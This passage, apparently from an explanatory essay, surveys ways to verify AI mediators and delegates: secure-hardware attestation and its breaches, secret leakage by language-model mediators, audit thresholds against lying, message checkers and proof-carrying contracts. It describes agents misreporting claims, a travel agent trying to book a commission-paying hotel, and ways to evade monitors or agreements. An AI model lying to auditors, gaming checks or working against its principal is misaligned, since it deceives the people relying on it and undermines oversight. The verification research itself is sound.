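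Suppose player 2 hears "yield", obeys, and sees player 1 go straight. Under the honest plan, this happens a third of the time when player 2 hears "yield", so one such game doesn't show that anyone cheated. Three such results in a row would have a chance of only 1 in 27, but player 2 still would not know whom to blame. Player 1 might be ignoring honest advice and always going straight, or it might be using leaked information about player 2's advice. Player 2 can distinguish the two only when it hears "straight", which happens in one game out of four. If player 2 obeys, a player 1 that always goes straight would crash into it, while one with leaked information would yield.

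If the players meet only once, comparing their recommendations afterwards can reveal a dishonest mediator only if both were told "straight", because an honest mediator following the plan could have drawn any other pair. The comparison would not expose a mediator that always favoured player 1, so the principals need to check the process that produces the recommendations.

### What secure hardware proves

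A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer that runs a program in encrypted memory. The machine's owner and its other software should be unable to read or change what happens inside. Through a procedure called remote attestation, the hardware can also show outsiders which program it is running. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, explain how this works. For a mediator, the steps would be:

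1. Both principals read the mediator's program and compute its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program.
2. Each principal sends the machine a new random number.
3. The hardware computes the hash of the program it has loaded. It signs this hash and the random number with a secret key that it keeps protected.
4. Each principal verifies the signature with the matching public key and compares the hash with its own. The random number shows that the answer is not a copy of an old one.
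5. If everything matches, each principal sends its report in an encrypted form that only the protected program can read.

If the program tosses a coin or solves a linear program, this comes close to proving that the mediator follows its rule, because the principals can read the rule in the code. They then have to trust the hardware's manufacturer instead of whoever runs the machine.

The host can still suppress or delay outputs, or release only those it likes, as *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) points out. Suppose a host favours principal 1 and can run the coin toss up to three times without the principals noticing. It can then get L 87.5% of the time, and every result it releases will have a valid signature. To prevent this, the program can compute the toss from random numbers that both principals send with their reports, so that running it again gives the same answer.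 The principals should also agree beforehand on what happens if no result arrives.

Many agents call a language model over the internet and cannot attest the machine it runs on. For these agents, Grigor and colleagues use notarised records of the encrypted connection to show that an answer came from the named service. A call with this check typically takes less than three times as long as an ordinary call. The method assumes that the company behind the service supplies the model it says it does.

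### A language model as a confidential mediator

A program that solves equations cannot read two companies' contract demands and judge whether they are compatible. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025) proposed using a capable language model in a restricted environment as the trusted third party. The model must keep no memory between sessions, fixed rules must control where information can flow, and the parties must trust the model and believe it can do the job.

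Duddu and He built a system of this kind with secure hardware. They report that cryptographic methods for running a language model privately take hundreds of seconds per token (a word or part of one). Secure hardware is far faster, and *Conditional Recall* (2025) reports a slowdown of at most 7% on protected graphics processors.

The hardware does not stop the model from revealing secrets in its answers. If the parties ask for a fair price, the model might reveal that the seller would have accepted 22. Duddu and He therefore trained the model to resist attempts to extract secrets, and added a component that rewords any answer that still reveals one. In their tests, very little leaked, and performance on other tasks fell by less than 6 percentage points.

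Even a mediator that answers only "deal" or "no deal" can leak information if a player can keep asking. Suppose a buyer's highest acceptable price is between 0 and 100. A seller could open one session after another, each time claiming a minimum price in the middle of the remaining range. Each answer would halve the range, so seven sessions would reveal the buyer's limit to within 1. A model with no memory of earlier sessions could not detect the pattern, so something outside the model has to limit the number of sessions.

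Attestation also cannot show that the model's judgement is fair. It can certify that a particular model received particular instructions, such as "choose the format with the greater total value", but the model might still favour the principal that writes more fluently, or one whose delegate runs on the same model. Reading the code would not reveal such a bias, because nobody can predict a language model's judgements from its parameters. The principals can test for it by giving the model invented cases, then swapping the two sides' names and positions to see whether its decision changes. Attestation makes these tests more useful, because it confirms that the model they tested is the one that handles the real case.

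Delegates also have to respond sensibly to an attestation. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, studied a design in which an inventor's agent and an investor's agent negotiate inside secure hardware. The hardware releases only a final agreement and deletes everything if the agents fail to agree, so the inventor's agent can describe the invention without giving the investor a chance to take it.

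Bottazzi and Park gave 10 models the role of the inventor's agent and had another model score how much each revealed on a scale from 0 to 1. They simulated the attestations.

| What the agent learned | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It is not in secure hardware | 0.30 |
| It is in secure hardware, with no evidence | 0.45 |
| It is in secure hardware, and the attestation passes | 0.47 |
| It is in secure hardware, but the attestation fails | 0.09 |

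All 10 models revealed less after a failed attestation. A successful attestation had mixed effects, raising disclosure by 0.40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and lowering it by 0.53 for GPT-4o. The models revealed more when the prompt merely asserted that the hardware was secure, which a dishonest host could exploit. A principal can protect itself by checking the attestation with ordinary software and giving its delegate the secrets only if the check succeeds. The principal may still have to persuade the delegate to use them.

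Bottazzi and Park also note that outsiders could not measure disclosure in a real deployment, because the design hides the agents' messages. A regulator looking for price-fixing would have the same problem.

### When the hardware fails

Researchers have broken this kind of hardware repeatedly. Some attacks infer secrets from side effects of a computation, such as its timing or its pattern of memory use. Others tamper with the memory. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's version of the technology, lists several attacks published in 2025 and 2026, including some that insert a device between the processor and its memory. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) also cites attacks on Intel's version.

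Some attacks require no physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on the first AMD processors with this technology. The attack extracts the secret from which the processor derives its attestation-signing keys. With those keys, an attacker could sign an attestation for a program that never ran, and it would pass all the principals' checks.

A breach can therefore defeat both guarantees the principals want from the hardware, and they may never learn of it. The host is in the best position to attack, so neither principal, nor anyone who depends on one of them, should host the mediator. The principals could also divide their secrets between machines from different manufacturers and use secure multi-party computation, so that one breach would not expose everything. This is practical if the mediator applies a simple rule, but currently too slow if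 it uses a large language model.

### Auditing reports

Like secure computation, secure hardware does not make reports true. If a claim leaves records, such as computing bills, the mediator can audit a random sample. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, work out how often it has to. Let V be what an agent gains from a false claim that succeeds, L what it loses if an audit catches it, and p the probability of being caught. If false and true claims cost the same to write, lying does not pay as long as

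p × L ≥ (1 − p) × V, or equivalently p ≥ V / (V + L).

One experiment tested audits with two GPT-4.1 agents, a trader and a risk manager. The trader proposed transactions and made a few checkable claims about each, such as its purpose and whether its risk was within the limit. The risk manager then audited 30% of the proposals and accepted or rejected each one. A bad approval is an accepted proposal that broke the limits.

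| Gain from lying (V) | Loss if caught (L) | Detection rate needed | Bad approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 33% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 1 | 67% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 4 | 20% | 0.0% |

Bańka and Chudziak's own formula casts doubt on their conclusion that audits deter lying even when the temptation is high. A risk manager that audits 30% of proposals can catch at most 30% of false claims, which is enough to deter lying only in the last row. Bad approvals were also rare in the other rows, and they stayed below 1% when the risk manager never audited, so something other than audits must have kept them down. GPT-4.1 may have reported honestly by default, in which case the experiment provides little evidence about agents that respond to incentives.

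The claims themselves appeared to help a great deal, but much of the difference came from the experimenters' instructions. Among borderline proposals that were within the limits, the risk manager approved over 96% of those with claims and at most about 9% of those without. The experimenters had told it to reject borderline proposals without checkable claims.

The experiment also assumed that an audit always reveals the truth, which makes heavy penalties look safer than they are. In the format game, the mediator could deter exaggeration by checking about one strong claim in six and penalizing any lie it found with a mismatch. If one in ten checks of honest principals wrongly found a lie, the mediator would impose this penalty after about one in sixty honest strong claims, and both principals would suffer. Audits also help little when a claim leaves no records. Bills can show what a format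 costs a principal, but not how much the principal likes it, so the designer would still need the fee.

### Checking each message

Software can also check that agents follow the protocol while they negotiate. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, place a checker between two agents that communicate through Agent2Agent, a standard for messages between agents from different companies. The checker compares every message with the protocol's rules before delivering it. In a bargaining protocol, for example, it rejects an offer made out of turn or after the deadline. In an auction, it hides each bid from the other bidders until bidding closes.

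In one test, two agents divided 100 units each of two goods. Each agent valued a different good more highly, so an even split achieved only 75% of the possible welfare. Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout, each played 30 rounds per condition against a copy of themselves:

| | Average welfare achieved | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, rules only | 76% | 15 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, rules and checker | 78% | 8 points |
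| Llama 4 Scout, rules only | 84% | 7 points |
| Llama 4 Scout, rules and checker | 83% | 6 points |

The checker made the weaker model's results more consistent but hardly changed either model's average. The small drop in variation for Llama 4 Scout could be due to chance.

A second test shows that such a checker can miss bids that differ from an agent's true value. Three agents bid for an item worth 90, 65 and 40 to them, and the winner paid the second-highest bid, so honest bidding was optimal. With Llama 4 Scout, the agent that valued the item at 90 bid exactly 90 in all 30 auctions. With Llama 3.1 8B, it did so only once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100. The agent that valued the item most still won every time because the next-highest value was only 65. If a rival had valued the item at 85, a bid of 75 would have sent the item to the wrong agent. The checker could not have flagged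 that bid, because 75 is a valid bid and only the bidder knows what the item is worth to it.

Albayaydh and Zhao acknowledge that their checker also cannot detect manipulation in messages that obey the rules. The checker is most useful when the message itself shows whether an agent complied, as in the format game. If the mediator recommends S, the checker can refuse to deliver free-form text. The principals then no longer depend on self-enforcement, but this in effect bans L, so they need to have agreed to give the checker that power.

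### Contracts that require a proof

Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, propose a stricter system that blocks any action an agent cannot prove to be allowed:

1. The parties write a contract in a formal language. It contains clauses that must hold at every moment, a goal, and terms for what happens if the agent does not reach the goal.
2. The agent works inside a program called the Airlock, which both parties check by remote attestation. The Airlock holds the money and documents involved, and the agent can reach the outside world only through it.
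3. Before each action, the agent submits a proof that the clauses will hold throughout, whatever the outside world does in response. The Airlock checks the proof and performs the action only if the proof is correct.
4. When the agent proves that it has reached the goal, the Airlock releases the payment, and the client cannot block it. If the deadline comes first, the client gets a refund.

Checking a proof is easy, even if the agent has to work hard to find it. In the main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The agent may spend at most €2,000, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. The agency gets €300 when the trip is ready. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the hotel has no recorded rating, so no valid proof exists and the Airlock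 blocks the booking.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the clauses hold even if the agent is malicious, but their proof covers only the contract's formal state, which is its records of spending, bookings and so on. The contract protects the family only if two further conditions hold. The first, fidelity, is that the records remain a valid description of the world. The second, adequacy, is that whenever the records satisfy the clauses, the real situation is one the parties intended to allow.

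The travel contract could fail in either of these ways. If a hotel adds a €150 fee after the agent has committed €1,900, the family pays €2,050 while the records still show €1,900. The contract can prevent this by recording the largest possible charge in advance, provided the payment service enforces that limit. If a hotel cancels after confirming, the record "the hotel issued a confirmation" remains true even though the family has no room, and the agency could still collect its €300.

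Adequacy fails if the parties forget a requirement. A contract that requires a flight and a hotel but does not require their dates to match would allow a useless trip. Hotel quality is even harder to specify because no formula defines it, so the contract accepts a score from a language model that the parties chose beforehand. If a hotel words its description to get a 7 from the model, the agent can prove the score, but not that the family will like the hotel. Manipulated text can therefore influence this system as well.

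The guarantee is strongest for what the Airlock controls directly. In the format game, it could send every message itself, so a clause requiring S would be as reliable as the Airlock. Once principal 1 had signed, its hidden payment for using L would not matter. The guarantee would be weaker for a clause requiring the principals to negotiate in good faith, because it would depend on someone's judgement.

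Ciliberto and colleagues have not yet evaluated the system in practice, and their guarantees cover one agent under one contract. Agents may fail to find proofs in time. The parties rely on attestation to know that the Airlock is genuine, so a hardware breach could undermine the contract even if every proof is correct.

### Agreements that depend on interpretation

Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes a possible system in which each principal tells a delegate what it wants, and the delegates negotiate through a neutral mediator. The mediator receives private information from every side and looks for a deal that all of them would welcome. A trusted third party would run the mediator, or for higher stakes it could be cryptographically secure, with public code. Forethought accepts that no such system can always make honesty the best policy without giving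 up many good deals, so it aims for one where lying rarely helps, or where it is hard to tell when lying would help.

Another sketch covers monitoring after a deal. Two organisations jointly hire an AI auditor to answer specific questions about one of them. The auditor examines that organisation's confidential data and asks for anything that seems missing. It then reports its conclusions to both, and its confidence that it had proper access, before deleting the data. A company could use this to show that its suppliers meet certain standards without naming them. The authors think high-stakes versions would need more reliability and security than is possible today.

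In the online discussion of the sketches, one reader objected that AI makes plausible evidence easy to fabricate. One of the authors replied that the auditor would have to investigate actively, perhaps with robots and cameras, because a whole world that stays consistent under questioning is much harder to fake than a set of documents.

The reader then raised a more basic problem. Many commitments concern things no camera can see, such as what a contract was meant to achieve, or whether a series of actions amounts to compliance or evasion. An auditor that rules on such questions may just officially approve whichever account fits the format it expects. The author answered that a capable system can infer a good deal from what it observes, but that the main aim was to widen the range of things people can make agreements about, not to settle these hard cases.

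This reply is reasonable but concedes much of the objection. An auditor could verify that a company did not run certain computers last month, but would find it harder to judge whether the company honoured a promise not to seek an unfair advantage. The parties can reduce the problem by writing their agreement in terms of observable actions, but an agent that wants to evade the agreement would then know exactly which actions to avoid.

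A third sketch, on arbitration, offers a partial remedy. An AI arbitrator would extract the key terms from a contract, and the parties would confirm its interpretation before the deal begins. They could also have it decide borderline cases then, before either side knows which ruling would favour them. In cases that nobody foresaw, the parties could appeal to human reviewers and ultimately to the courts.
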